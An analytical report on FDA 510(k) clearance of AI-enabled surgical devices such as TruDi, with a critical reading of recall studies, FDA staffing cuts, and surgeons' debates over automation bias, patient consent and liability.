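A manufacturer must apply at least 90 days before it starts selling the device, according to the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014). It names an older device, the predicate, and cannot sell the new one until the FDA agrees that the two are "substantially equivalent". DiMe's *510(k) Decision Making Flowchart*, from the Digital Medicine Society, sets out the order of the review, which goes roughly like this:

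1. Is the predicate legally on the market?
2. Do the two devices have the same intended use?
3. Do they have the same technological characteristics? If so, they are equivalent.
4. If not, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If so, the application fails.
5. If the questions are the same, are the manufacturer's test methods acceptable, and do the results show equivalence?

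AI usually matters at the fourth step. Suppose a company sells planning software in which surgeons outline arteries by hand, and then develops a program that outlines them automatically. The technology is new, but the intended use is the same, and the company can argue that the safety question is still whether the outlines are in the right place. If the reviewers agree, the company can answer that question with measurements on stored scans and does not have to show that operations go better with the program.

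This is a sensible way to check an outline, but it can miss a change in how surgeons behave. A surgeon who accepts a finished outline may not look at the artery as closely as one who has to draw it. Tests on stored scans cannot show whether users notice the software's mistakes, which is arguably a new safety question.

If the FDA rejects the comparison, the device falls into Class III, the highest-risk device class. (For recalls, Class I is the most serious.) Class III devices typically need premarket approval, which requires much stronger evidence. For a lower-risk novel device, the company can instead request De Novo classification, which requires evidence that the device is safe and effective in its own right.

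A cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next one, so small differences can add up over a long chain. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 97% of the surgical meshes the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015 traced back to six devices from before 1976. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) notes that in 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, recommended phasing out the 510(k) process.

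The process remained in place, and it has advantages. When a company makes a modest change to a well-understood device, a new trial may delay an improvement and add little to what doctors know. The law also limits FDA reviewers to requesting the minimum information needed to judge equivalence, so they cannot demand a clinical trial if bench tests are enough.

### When a software update needs a new application

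The manufacturer is the first to judge whether a change to its device affects safety or effectiveness enough to need a new clearance. Under the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), it should start with what it intends the change to do. Improvements count too, so an update meant to significantly improve clinical results probably needs a new application.

The company should then assess the risks, including unintended ones. For example, an operating system upgrade might disturb the code that controls a piece of hardware. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, under the 2016 draft of this guidance a change was likely to need a new application if it could create a hazardous situation or affect how the device works clinically. Security fixes that changed nothing else would typically not need one.

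A company that decides not to apply must still review the change and keep records of it. FDA investigators can ask for those records, but they might not do so before the update reaches patients.

TruDi's makers probably added its AI in this way. Acclarent described the AI as "a leap forward", which seems at odds with a judgement that it could not significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Both could be true, because a feature can save surgeons time without changing the result of the operation. The makers' risk assessment would show how they reasoned, but it is not public.

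Congress has also shaped these rules. In 2011 the FDA issued new guidance on when changes to a device need an application, and manufacturers objected that the number of applications would rise sharply. Congress withdrew the guidance the following year, according to the law firm Sidley (2017).

### What the recall study found

Reuters cited a research letter in the journal *JAMA Health Forum* as evidence that AI devices reach the market with too little testing. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They linked 60 of the devices, or 6.3%, to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 79 (43%) came within 12 months of the device's clearance.

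The researchers counted every pairing of a recall number with a device, so a recall number that covered five listed devices would count five times, and the 182 recalls are not all separate faults. The recalled devices averaged three recalls each, but the number varied widely, so a few devices accounted for a large part of the total.

The researchers also did not establish how many recalls involved the AI. They attributed 109 to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost function. AI could cause either, but so could a faulty sensor or an ordinary programming mistake. Another 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, which probably had little to do with AI.

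### Whether AI devices have "twice the recall rate"

Reuters' misleading phrase came partly from the letter, in which Lee and colleagues wrote that the 43% was about double "the rate" for all 510(k) devices. The 43% is the share of recalls that came early, not the share of devices that manufacturers recalled.

That second share was lower for AI devices. The table compares the letter with two studies of 510(k) devices in general and another study of AI devices, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

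| Study | Devices | Share recalled | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 950 AI devices | 6.3% | To November 2024 |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 AI devices | 4.8% | To August 2024 |
| Dubin and colleagues | 28,246 devices cleared through 510(k), 2008–2017 | 10.7% | 2 to 12 years after clearance |
| Dhawan and colleagues | 48,376 devices cleared through 510(k), 2008–2023 | 11.1% | Median of 9.6 years after clearance |

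These figures do not show that AI devices are safer, because many of the devices are new and their makers have had less time to discover faults.

The same problem distorts the 43%. If devices' risk of recall stayed constant, a third of the recalls in three years of follow-up would fall in the first year, compared with a tenth of those in ten years. Newer devices would therefore show a larger share of early recalls even if they were no more prone to early faults. Lee and colleagues list the short follow-up of devices cleared after 2022 among their study's limitations.

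The doubling is also hard to check. Lee and colleagues cite Dubin and colleagues for the comparison, but the text of that paper does not give the share of recalls that came in the first year. The two teams counted recalls differently, since Dubin and colleagues treated all recalls of a device on the same date as one.

Estimates that allow for different follow-up times make a fairer comparison. Lee and colleagues estimated that 3.4% of AI devices had a first recall within one year and 8.2% within five. Dubin and colleagues estimated that 12.6% of all 510(k) devices had a first recall within nine years. If those recalls came at a steady pace, about 1.5% of devices would have had one within one year and 7% within five. On that assumption, AI devices were roughly twice as likely to have a recall within one year, but only slightly more likely within five.

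So AI devices may well have more early recalls, even though Reuters' wording was wrong. But the steady pace is only an assumption, and AI devices might not be recalled more often than other imaging equipment. Most of them are for radiology, and radiology devices of all kinds have an unusually high recall rate, 16.1% in Dubin and colleagues' study.

### What recalls reveal about harm

A recall shows that a manufacturer had a problem to correct, but the problem may not have injured anyone. The FDA's recall classes are also an unreliable guide to harm. Dubin and colleagues point to a metal-on-metal hip implant whose Class II recall had a far larger effect on public health than the Class I recall of a surgical stapler cleared in the same year. Essure, a sterilisation device, raised major safety concerns without a formal recall.

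An early recall can reflect well on a company if its staff found the fault quickly. A company that never looks for faults will have few recalls until something goes badly wrong.

Dubin and colleagues also found that devices with premarket approval, which they describe as requiring a clinical trial, had 2.7 times the recall hazard of 510(k) devices. The FDA requires premarket approval for the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, which are more likely to have serious problems whatever tests they go through. The higher hazard therefore isn't evidence that trials make devices worse.

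The same caution applies to the two associations that Lee and colleagues found. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds, and these companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggested investor pressure as an explanation, but these companies may instead be larger and sell more units, which gives users more chances to find a fault. They may also build more of their AI into machines such as scanners, which can break in ways that software alone cannot. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of AI devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of standalone software. Lee and colleagues adjusted their results for clearance year and medical specialty, but not for whether a device included hardware.

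The link between recalls and missing validation is also weaker in the newer study. In Ren and colleagues' raw figures, manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment, the estimated risk of a recall within a year for a typical imaging device was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. Devices whose records did not show whether they had a study had 1.39 times the hazard of recall of those with one, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no link.

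That analysis may instead understate the link between limited testing and recalls. Its statistical method pulls weak effects towards zero, and it adjusts for reported malfunctions, which poor testing could itself cause. Together, the two studies make it likely that less-tested AI devices have more recalls, but not that the lack of testing causes them.

### Whether clinical trials would catch the danger

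Lee and colleagues proposed that the FDA either require testing on patients before clearance or issue clearances that lapse unless the company produces confirming data. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, described the second option as "approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work" (Optometry Times, 2025). *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) reports that almost no cleared AI device has been studied to see whether patients do better.

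However, an ordinary trial would probably not have revealed a risk of stroke from TruDi. If a carotid injury normally happens in 1 of 2,000 sinus operations, there would be an 86% chance that no patient in a 300-person trial had one. Researchers would need about 47,000 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that risk.

A smaller study could still show how often the AI's outlines were wrong and whether surgeons noticed. Detecting rare injuries requires collecting results after the device goes on sale. A clearance that expires would suit that purpose better than a trial beforehand, because the company could no longer sell the device if it did not collect the data.

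### Everhart's criticism and the staff cuts

Alexander Everhart, an instructor at Washington University's medical school in St. Louis, told Reuters that the FDA's traditional approach was "not up to the task of ensuring AI-enabled technologies are safe and effective". Companies have long presented new devices as updates of old ones, but Everhart thinks AI adds a new uncertainty to that practice. The published summaries of TruDi's clearances are consistent with his criticism, because they do not show how accurately its software outlined anatomy.

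Five current and former FDA scientists who had reviewed AI devices complained to Reuters about staffing. Around 2022 the agency began hiring more AI specialists, many for the Division of Imaging, Diagnostics and Software Reliability. The specialists tried to "break" the algorithms by testing them in varied clinical situations, and explained the results to senior regulators. One former employee said some of those regulators had "no idea how these technologies work".

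The division had grown to about 40 people by early 2025, when the Trump administration's cost-cutting began. About 15 of its AI scientists then left, some through layoffs and some by choice. The Digital Health Center of Excellence, which wrote policy on AI devices, lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff. Two former employees said that the workload of some reviewers had nearly doubled. That claim is plausible, because 25 people doing the work of 40 would each have 60% more to do even if the number of applications stayed the same.

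The two stroke patients in Texas had their operations in 2022 and 2023, before the cuts, so the cuts cannot explain what happened to them. If TruDi's makers added the AI without a new application, even a fully staffed division would have had nothing to review before the launch. The staffing problem is a reason to worry about devices the FDA has reviewed since 2025, and it would also make it harder for the agency to investigate reports about older ones.

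Andrew Nixon, a spokesperson for the health department, replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and continues to recruit people with AI expertise. This does not answer Everhart, who objects to the traditional standards. It only partly answers the scientists, because an agency can keep its standards and still have too few people to apply them. Reuters quoted no figures from Nixon on how many specialists the FDA had hired since the cuts.

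AdvaMed, the device industry's association, also opposed losing the specialists, but its fear was that reviews would be slow and overcautious, according to the MD+DI article republished by Patsnap Synapse. There is little sign of a general slowdown so far. The FDA's list of AI devices grew by 257 entries between the Reuters investigation and September 2026, though the total does not show how long each review took or how thorough it was.

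The speed of the FDA's review is probably not the problem in TruDi's case. The agency spent 149 days on the second version, and with more time, reviewers still would not have learned how often the software missed an artery unless they had asked for that data. The stronger criticism of the 510(k) route is that it lets companies leave such questions unanswered.

### What has happened since February 2026

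As of early December 2026, no outlet appears to have reported any FDA action on TruDi in response to the Reuters investigation, though the agency could be looking into the device privately. In October, Integra was preparing to promote its ear, nose and throat products and sponsor research presentations at a specialists' annual meeting, according to Ortho Spine News' *Integra LifeSciences to Highlight ENT and Instruments Portfolios* (2026).

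The FDA has been working on broader rules. In September it published a 50-page draft on what companies should submit when they seek permission to sell surgical robots. Its topics include control of an instrument's position, software, clinical data and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). The agency also planned a workshop for 2 and 3 December on robots that operate autonomously or at a distance. This work is unlikely to directly affect TruDi, which is not a robot.

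The FDA's draft guidance from January 2025, published more than a year before the Reuters investigation, is more relevant. It covers what companies should submit for AI devices and how they should manage them after launch. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the next 12 months. Even the final version will be a set of recommendations, because FDA guidance is not legally binding.

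The agency has also continued to authorise AI for use during operations. In July 2026 it granted De Novo classification to TESSA, Smith+Nephew's navigation system for arthroscopy (keyhole surgery on joints). According to *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* (Eydis, 2026), TESSA's AI builds a 3D model of the patient's anatomy from an MRI or CT scan, and the system lays the model over the live video. A mistake in the model could therefore appear in the surgeon's view of the joint.

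The headline is slightly misleading, because De Novo classification is not a 510(k) clearance. Smith+Nephew had to justify TESSA without relying on equivalence to an older device, which is closer to what critics of the 510(k) route want. But a De Novo device can serve as the older device, or predicate, in a later 510(k) application, so a competitor with a similar system may be able to cite TESSA.

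## What surgeons and patient-safety organisations said about the pace of adoption

Surgeons and patient-safety specialists were already debating how quickly AI should enter operating rooms when Reuters published its investigation. Most of their statements since then do not mention the investigation. Their statements add no evidence about TruDi, but they show what people who work in or around operating rooms want to know before trusting such a device.

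### Few direct responses, and none from the sinus surgeons' societies

The direct responses came from the trade press. They included the brief in which Paone complained of "bad vibes" and the MD+DI article republished by Patsnap Synapse. Maria Palombini of the IEEE Standards Organization, who was not replying to Reuters, told MD+DI that it was "too early to tell" how much AI would improve healthcare and that validating the results would be "a challenge for everybody". She thought AI could make a large difference if its developers show that they can deploy it responsibly and keep checking the outcomes. She did not say whether surgeons should use the tools in the meantime.

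The American Academy of Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery (AAO-HNS) and the American Rhinologic Society represent the American surgeons most likely to use TruDi. As of early December 2026, neither appears to have responded publicly to the investigation. Among the recent statements in AAO-HNS's *Position Statements*, the 2026 entry concerns noise at music venues. In April, the American Rhinologic Society's *NOSEnews* (2026) advertised a summer session on AI called "Sinus-GPT" and a March course at the laboratory of Integra, which sells TruDi, but did not mention TruDi or injuries during navigated surgery. The society also streamed a course from the headquarters of Medtronic, a rival maker of navigation systems, so its ties are to the industry generally. It may have stayed silent simply because the public evidence is thin and the lawsuits are unresolved.

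The Academy had approved a position on AI three months before the investigation. AAO-HNS's *Artificial Intelligence in Otolaryngology* (2025) lists over-reliance among the risks, calls for rigorous evaluation and continued monitoring, and states that ear, nose and throat specialists "remain ultimately responsible for patient care". That responsibility is hardest to meet in the operations where navigation is most useful, because the surgeon has good reason to rely on the screen and little room for error if it is wrong. AAO-HNS (2002), for example, includes disease in the sphenoid sinus and disease touching the carotid artery among the cases that may justify computer-aided surgery.

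Individual specialists have also written about AI in general. A trainee wrote in ENTtoday that doctors' caution usually reflects missing validation and oversight, not a dislike of technology. The article quotes Eric Gantwerker, a paediatric ear, nose and throat surgeon: "The AI you use today is the worst AI you will ever use". It is unsafe to assume this about any one device, though it may be true of the field. Acclarent recalled TruDi software in 2023 because of a fault that the FDA attributes to a design change. Li (2026) introduced a journal issue of 15 papers in October 2026 by warning, in *Artificial Intelligence in Otolaryngology*, that good technical performance does not establish that a tool helps patients.

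### Jacobs on accountability and the example of aviation

Lenworth Jacobs, a professor of surgery at the University of Connecticut, argued broadly for caution in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, published in the American College of Surgeons' *Bulletin* on 3 June 2026. The article gives his personal view, which does not necessarily reflect the College's, and does not mention Reuters or TruDi.

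Jacobs worries that when an AI-guided operation goes wrong, it will be unclear whether the surgeon, the hospital, the manufacturer or the programmer is accountable. He wants the profession to settle this before accidents happen. His model is aviation, which was once dangerous and became very safe through common standards, training, certification and international coordination. He wants an effort comparable to the earlier work of the College and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, in setting standards for surgical care.

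The comparison with aviation is useful, but it does not settle what evidence a device like TruDi would need. *The digital scalpel*, an August 2026 article, says that autopilots made flying much safer, but warns that operators who depend heavily on automated systems can lose manual skill and become worse at noticing faults.

In Jacobs's most striking examples, a robot removes gallbladders on its own, and a surgeon in London uses one to operate on a patient in Gibraltar. He sets out a six-level scale of autonomy, from Level 0, where a person does everything, to Level 5, where a robot operates unsupervised. TruDi doesn't move any instruments, so it belongs at the bottom of that scale, but a wrong display can still lead a surgeon into an artery. Because the scale is based on who controls the instruments, it misses much of the risk from software that only gives advice.

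He is also concerned about industry money, and cites a study in which surgeons who received more of it used surgical robots more. The influence could run in either direction, because companies also hire surgeons who already like their products. Jacobs adds that AI systems can record every movement and the length of an operation, but not later complications, which might reward speed over safety.

### ECRI's warning and its survey

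The American nonprofit ECRI tests medical devices and investigates safety problems. In an announcement that does not mention Reuters, ECRI's vice president for devices, Scott Lucas, said the organisation had "persistently emphasized the risk of adopting AI with insufficient scrutiny". He acknowledged AI's "tremendous potential" but said nobody has a clear picture of how it affects patients, because healthcare has no central system for tracking how often these tools are wrong.

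ECRI supported this with a survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported an AI error that had reached a patient or affected a care decision.

These figures are shares of respondents, not error rates, so someone who saw one bad output in a year counts the same as someone who saw one every day. An error that affected a decision may not have harmed anyone. People whose job is to look for mistakes may hear of more of them than other hospital staff, or may miss those that clinicians quietly correct. The announcement does not explain how ECRI chose its respondents, and even if the sample were random, a result of 9% in a sample this size would be compatible with a true figure of about 5% to 15%.

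The survey is also weak evidence about surgery. Respondents most often encountered ambient scribes (37%), which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes, followed by clinical chatbots and decision support built into electronic health records (31% each). The most informative result may be that 35% of the safety leaders surveyed were unsure whether they had seen a wrong output, so reported errors are probably an undercount.

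### A new channel for reports, and two lists of hazards

ECRI has run a free, confidential network for reporting problems with medical devices since 1972. It has added a way to report suspected AI errors, including those that staff catch before they reach a patient. ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a hazard, they warn manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators.

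Reports to ECRI could fill some of the gaps in the FDA's system, which does not require hospitals to report malfunctions. But they cannot show how often AI tools fail, because reporting is voluntary and ECRI would also need to know how many times hospitals had used each tool. Reuters' TruDi figures also lack the number of uses.

AI topped both of ECRI's annual rankings for 2026, but neither top entry concerns surgical devices. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, which predates the Reuters investigation, lists no surgical AI device among its top ten hazards. Its closest link to the operating room is a test question about the return electrode, a pad that carries current safely out of the body during electrosurgery. A chatbot wrongly approved placing the pad over the patient's shoulder blade, which could cause burns.

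The other ranking, in ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access*, covers patient safety more broadly. Its top concern is the use of AI in diagnosis, and ECRI recommends "a balanced approach to adoption". Failure to recognise and report harm is fifth, and a culture of blame that discourages staff from speaking up is eighth. Both could limit what the new reporting channel receives. ECRI's experts choose the entries from incident reports, research and other sources, so the absence of surgical AI means that they judged other problems more pressing, not that the devices are safe.

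### The case for adoption with guardrails

Supporters of surgical AI accept most of these risks, but they argue that caution leaves some patients without operations that the technology could make possible. Congdon (2026) presented this argument in *AI in the OR*, a news report in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR), through the example of Ehsan Jazini, a surgeon at the Virginia Spine Institute. Jazini uses AI to take measurements, bring information from earlier scans into the operation and study his patients' outcomes. He recalled a complicated but successful operation in which AI helped with the planning and supported a robot during the surgery. He said the risks might have ruled it out 15 or 20 years earlier.

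One success is not enough to tell how much the AI contributed, because robots, imaging and surgical technique also changed over those years. Jazini, who disclosed no financial ties to the products, expected the technology to let surgeons treat more people more safely, but said "it has to be done with guardrails".

Congdon cited a "recent recall" of TruDi to illustrate the question of who is liable when an autonomous system fails, but did not mention Reuters. The example is poor because TruDi is not autonomous and the latest of its three known recalls began almost three years before the article.

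Daniel Donoho, a paediatric neurosurgeon in Washington, D.C., set stricter conditions in *Why AI Can't Yet Perform in the Operating Room*, an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. He "absolutely" supports letting AI make suggestions or intervene during a procedure, provided that researchers have carefully studied the interaction and shown that it helps, and that they continue to monitor its effects. He considers monitoring the most important condition because AI systems can fail in unexpected ways.

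The Chicago Booth article bases its case for AI on access to surgery. Millions of necessary operations never take place, partly because so few people can perform them safely. One of Donoho's colleagues, Margaux Masson-Forsythe, doubted that poorly resourced hospitals need AI first, and suggested that better cameras and microscopes and more clinicians might matter more. These hospitals may also have the fewest specialists able to notice when the software is wrong.

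Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026) surveyed surgeons for *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?* and found that they expected AI to be very useful, especially for identifying anatomy, which is what TruSeg does. The survey measured expectations, so it cannot show that patients benefit.

Some of the better evidence for AI comes from uses outside the operation. A September 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, describes a randomised study in which AI-supported coaching improved practising surgeons' performance. They also became better at achieving the "critical view of safety", the clear view of the anatomy a surgeon should have before cutting in gallbladder surgery. Orthopaedic surgeons and executives interviewed by Eydis (2026) in *AI's biggest gains are happening outside the orthopedic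 OR* expected the early benefits to come in planning, paperwork and identifying patients who are recovering poorly.

### Over-reliance and loss of skill

An experiment published in *Surgical Endoscopy* in 2026 casts doubt on the expectation, shared by nearly everyone on both sides, that the surgeon will catch the software's mistakes. According to STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a summary in a surgical newsletter, the researchers showed 19 surgeons still images from robotic gallbladder operations with mock-up suggestions for where to cut, some of them deliberately wrong. The surgeons accepted 43 of the 71 wrong suggestions (61%) and 77% of the correct ones.

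The surgeons' overall accuracy was 65.4%. Together, these figures imply that about 160 of the 231 suggestions were correct, so a surgeon who accepted every suggestion would have scored about 69%, slightly better than the surgeons did. But accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, and rejecting one wrong cut may be worth needlessly rejecting several good ones.

Surgeons might do better in a real operation, where they can move the camera and feel the tissue, or worse under time pressure. The test was also about suggested cuts, not instrument position. Its results are still a reason to test the surgeon and the software together before relying on the surgeon as the safeguard.

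The experiment concerned automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, an August 2026 paper, points out that the bias includes failing to act because the system gave no alert. A surgeon using TruDi could make that mistake near an artery that the software had failed to outline.

Loss of skill is a slower problem. If software always identifies the anatomy, trainees may never learn to do it reliably themselves. Jazini conceded that this is "a major concern for a lot of training programs". The cardiac surgery paper proposes testing for it by removing the guidance and seeing whether the trainee still performs well. The coaching study suggests that AI can teach skills as well as replace them, depending on whether it explains a decision or only supplies it.

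### What patients should be told

Jacobs thinks patients should know who or what is performing the operation, what could go wrong and who is accountable. Jazini said he has long discussions with patients before robotic surgery and shows them examples. Patients seem to want this information too. In the interviews reported in *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, participants wanted to know which steps the surgeon would perform and which the robot would. All of them expected the surgeon to be physically present.

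Consent is less straightforward for a device like TruDi, because the surgeon performs every step and the AI works in the background. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues say in *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery* that surgeons should still explain the software's role, its particular risks and the alternatives to using it, and disclose their training and experience with the system. They wrote the paper for the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) in November 2025, before the Reuters investigation. Reuters did not report what either stroke patient in the Texas lawsuits knew about TruDi's AI before surgery.

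### Who answers when the guidance is wrong

The SAGES paper starts from the principle that AI does not relieve surgeons of their ordinary duty. The legal test is whether a surgeon acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have in the same circumstances. A surgeon who "blindly" follows advice that such a colleague would have recognised as wrong can be negligent. Courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines and diagnostic software.

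Overriding the AI does not guarantee protection from blame either. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a survey in which members of the public considered cases where an AI recommended departing from standard care. If the patient was harmed, doctors who rejected the advice were no safer from blame than those who followed it. The survey reflects the views of potential jurors and does not establish a legal rule, but it suggests that surgeons may be criticised whichever choice they make.

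The table applies the paper's account to four situations. Formal precedent is scarce, so these are likely lines of argument and not settled law.

| What the surgeon does | Who might answer for an injury |
|---|---|
| Follows bad advice that a careful surgeon would have recognised | The surgeon, possibly with the developer and hospital |
| Follows bad advice that a careful surgeon could not have recognised | More likely the developer or hospital, if either was at fault |
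| Overrides good advice | The surgeon, if a competent colleague would have followed it |
| Rejects advice to depart from standard care | The surgeon has a defence, but the public may not be more lenient |

A developer can be liable for a defective design, inadequate testing or a failure to warn users about known limits. A hospital can be liable for buying an unsuitable system, neglecting updates or continuing to use one that performs badly. Contracts may shift some of the cost between them. One injury can involve a developer that tests poorly, a hospital that does not monitor the software and a surgeon who does not question it.

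With a navigation system, the surgeon's liability would depend largely on whether they could have noticed the error. Touching a known landmark and checking the screen can reveal a bad registration, so a court might expect a careful surgeon to do this. It would be much harder to blame the surgeon for a fault that appears after the check.

Hashimoto and colleagues recommend that hospitals set up committees to vet and audit AI tools, and that surgeons be certified for particular systems, with training on how each system tends to fail and when to override it. Daniel Hashimoto, the lead author, is a consultant for the device maker Medtronic, though the paper's proposals would place more duties on developers as well as on surgeons and hospitals.

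### Disagreements about the facts

Jacobs describes rapid and widespread change, while the Chicago Booth article calls the operating room a lingering exception to the spread of medical AI. Reinke, Li and colleagues also found limited clinical use in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025). They drew on 92 experts and reported that the FDA's panel for general and plastic surgery had authorised only six AI devices, out of more than 1,000 across medicine. TechSpot's *For the first time, AI guides surgeons through a brain tumor operation* (August 2026) still treated live AI guidance during surgery as a novelty.

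Much of this disagreement comes from what each side counts. Jacobs cites more than 12 million operations with the da Vinci robot, but a surgeon controls that machine, and most of those operations provide little evidence about AI. The panel's figure of six leaves out devices that the FDA classifies under other specialties, such as those for joints or the brain. AI that interprets live video does seem to be rare, but AI that prepares scans and plans is more common, and TruDi has had that kind since 2021.

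A more important factual question is whether surgeons reliably catch AI errors, because many of the proposed guardrails depend on it. The gallbladder experiment suggests they may not, but it involved only 19 surgeons and no patients. Researchers could settle much of the question by putting known errors into realistic simulations and comparing how surgeons perform with and without the software.

### How much proof should come first

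None of these surgeons and organisations wants to ban AI from surgery or let hospitals adopt it without checks, but they differ over what must happen before its use spreads. Donoho wants proof of benefit as well as monitoring. Jacobs wants standards and clear responsibility in place early. ECRI's new channel mainly collects evidence from tools already in use, while Jazini is content to use AI now with safeguards and the patient's informed consent.

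Reinke and colleagues give good reasons for wanting more than accuracy scores. A high average can hide poor performance in the most difficult part of an operation. They also cite software that finds polyps during colonoscopy. It had improved detection in earlier tests, but in a randomised trial in community practice it lengthened the procedure and produced more irrelevant findings without helping doctors find more adenomas, the growths that can become cancer.

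Requiring a trial of that kind for every update would delay useful tools, and patients who might have benefited would go without them. As a compromise, the gallbladder review suggests starting with uses where an imperfect prediction does not lead directly to an irreversible action. An outline that a surgeon can check without time pressure before an operation would then need less proof than the same outline used to warn of an artery a few millimetres from a moving instrument.
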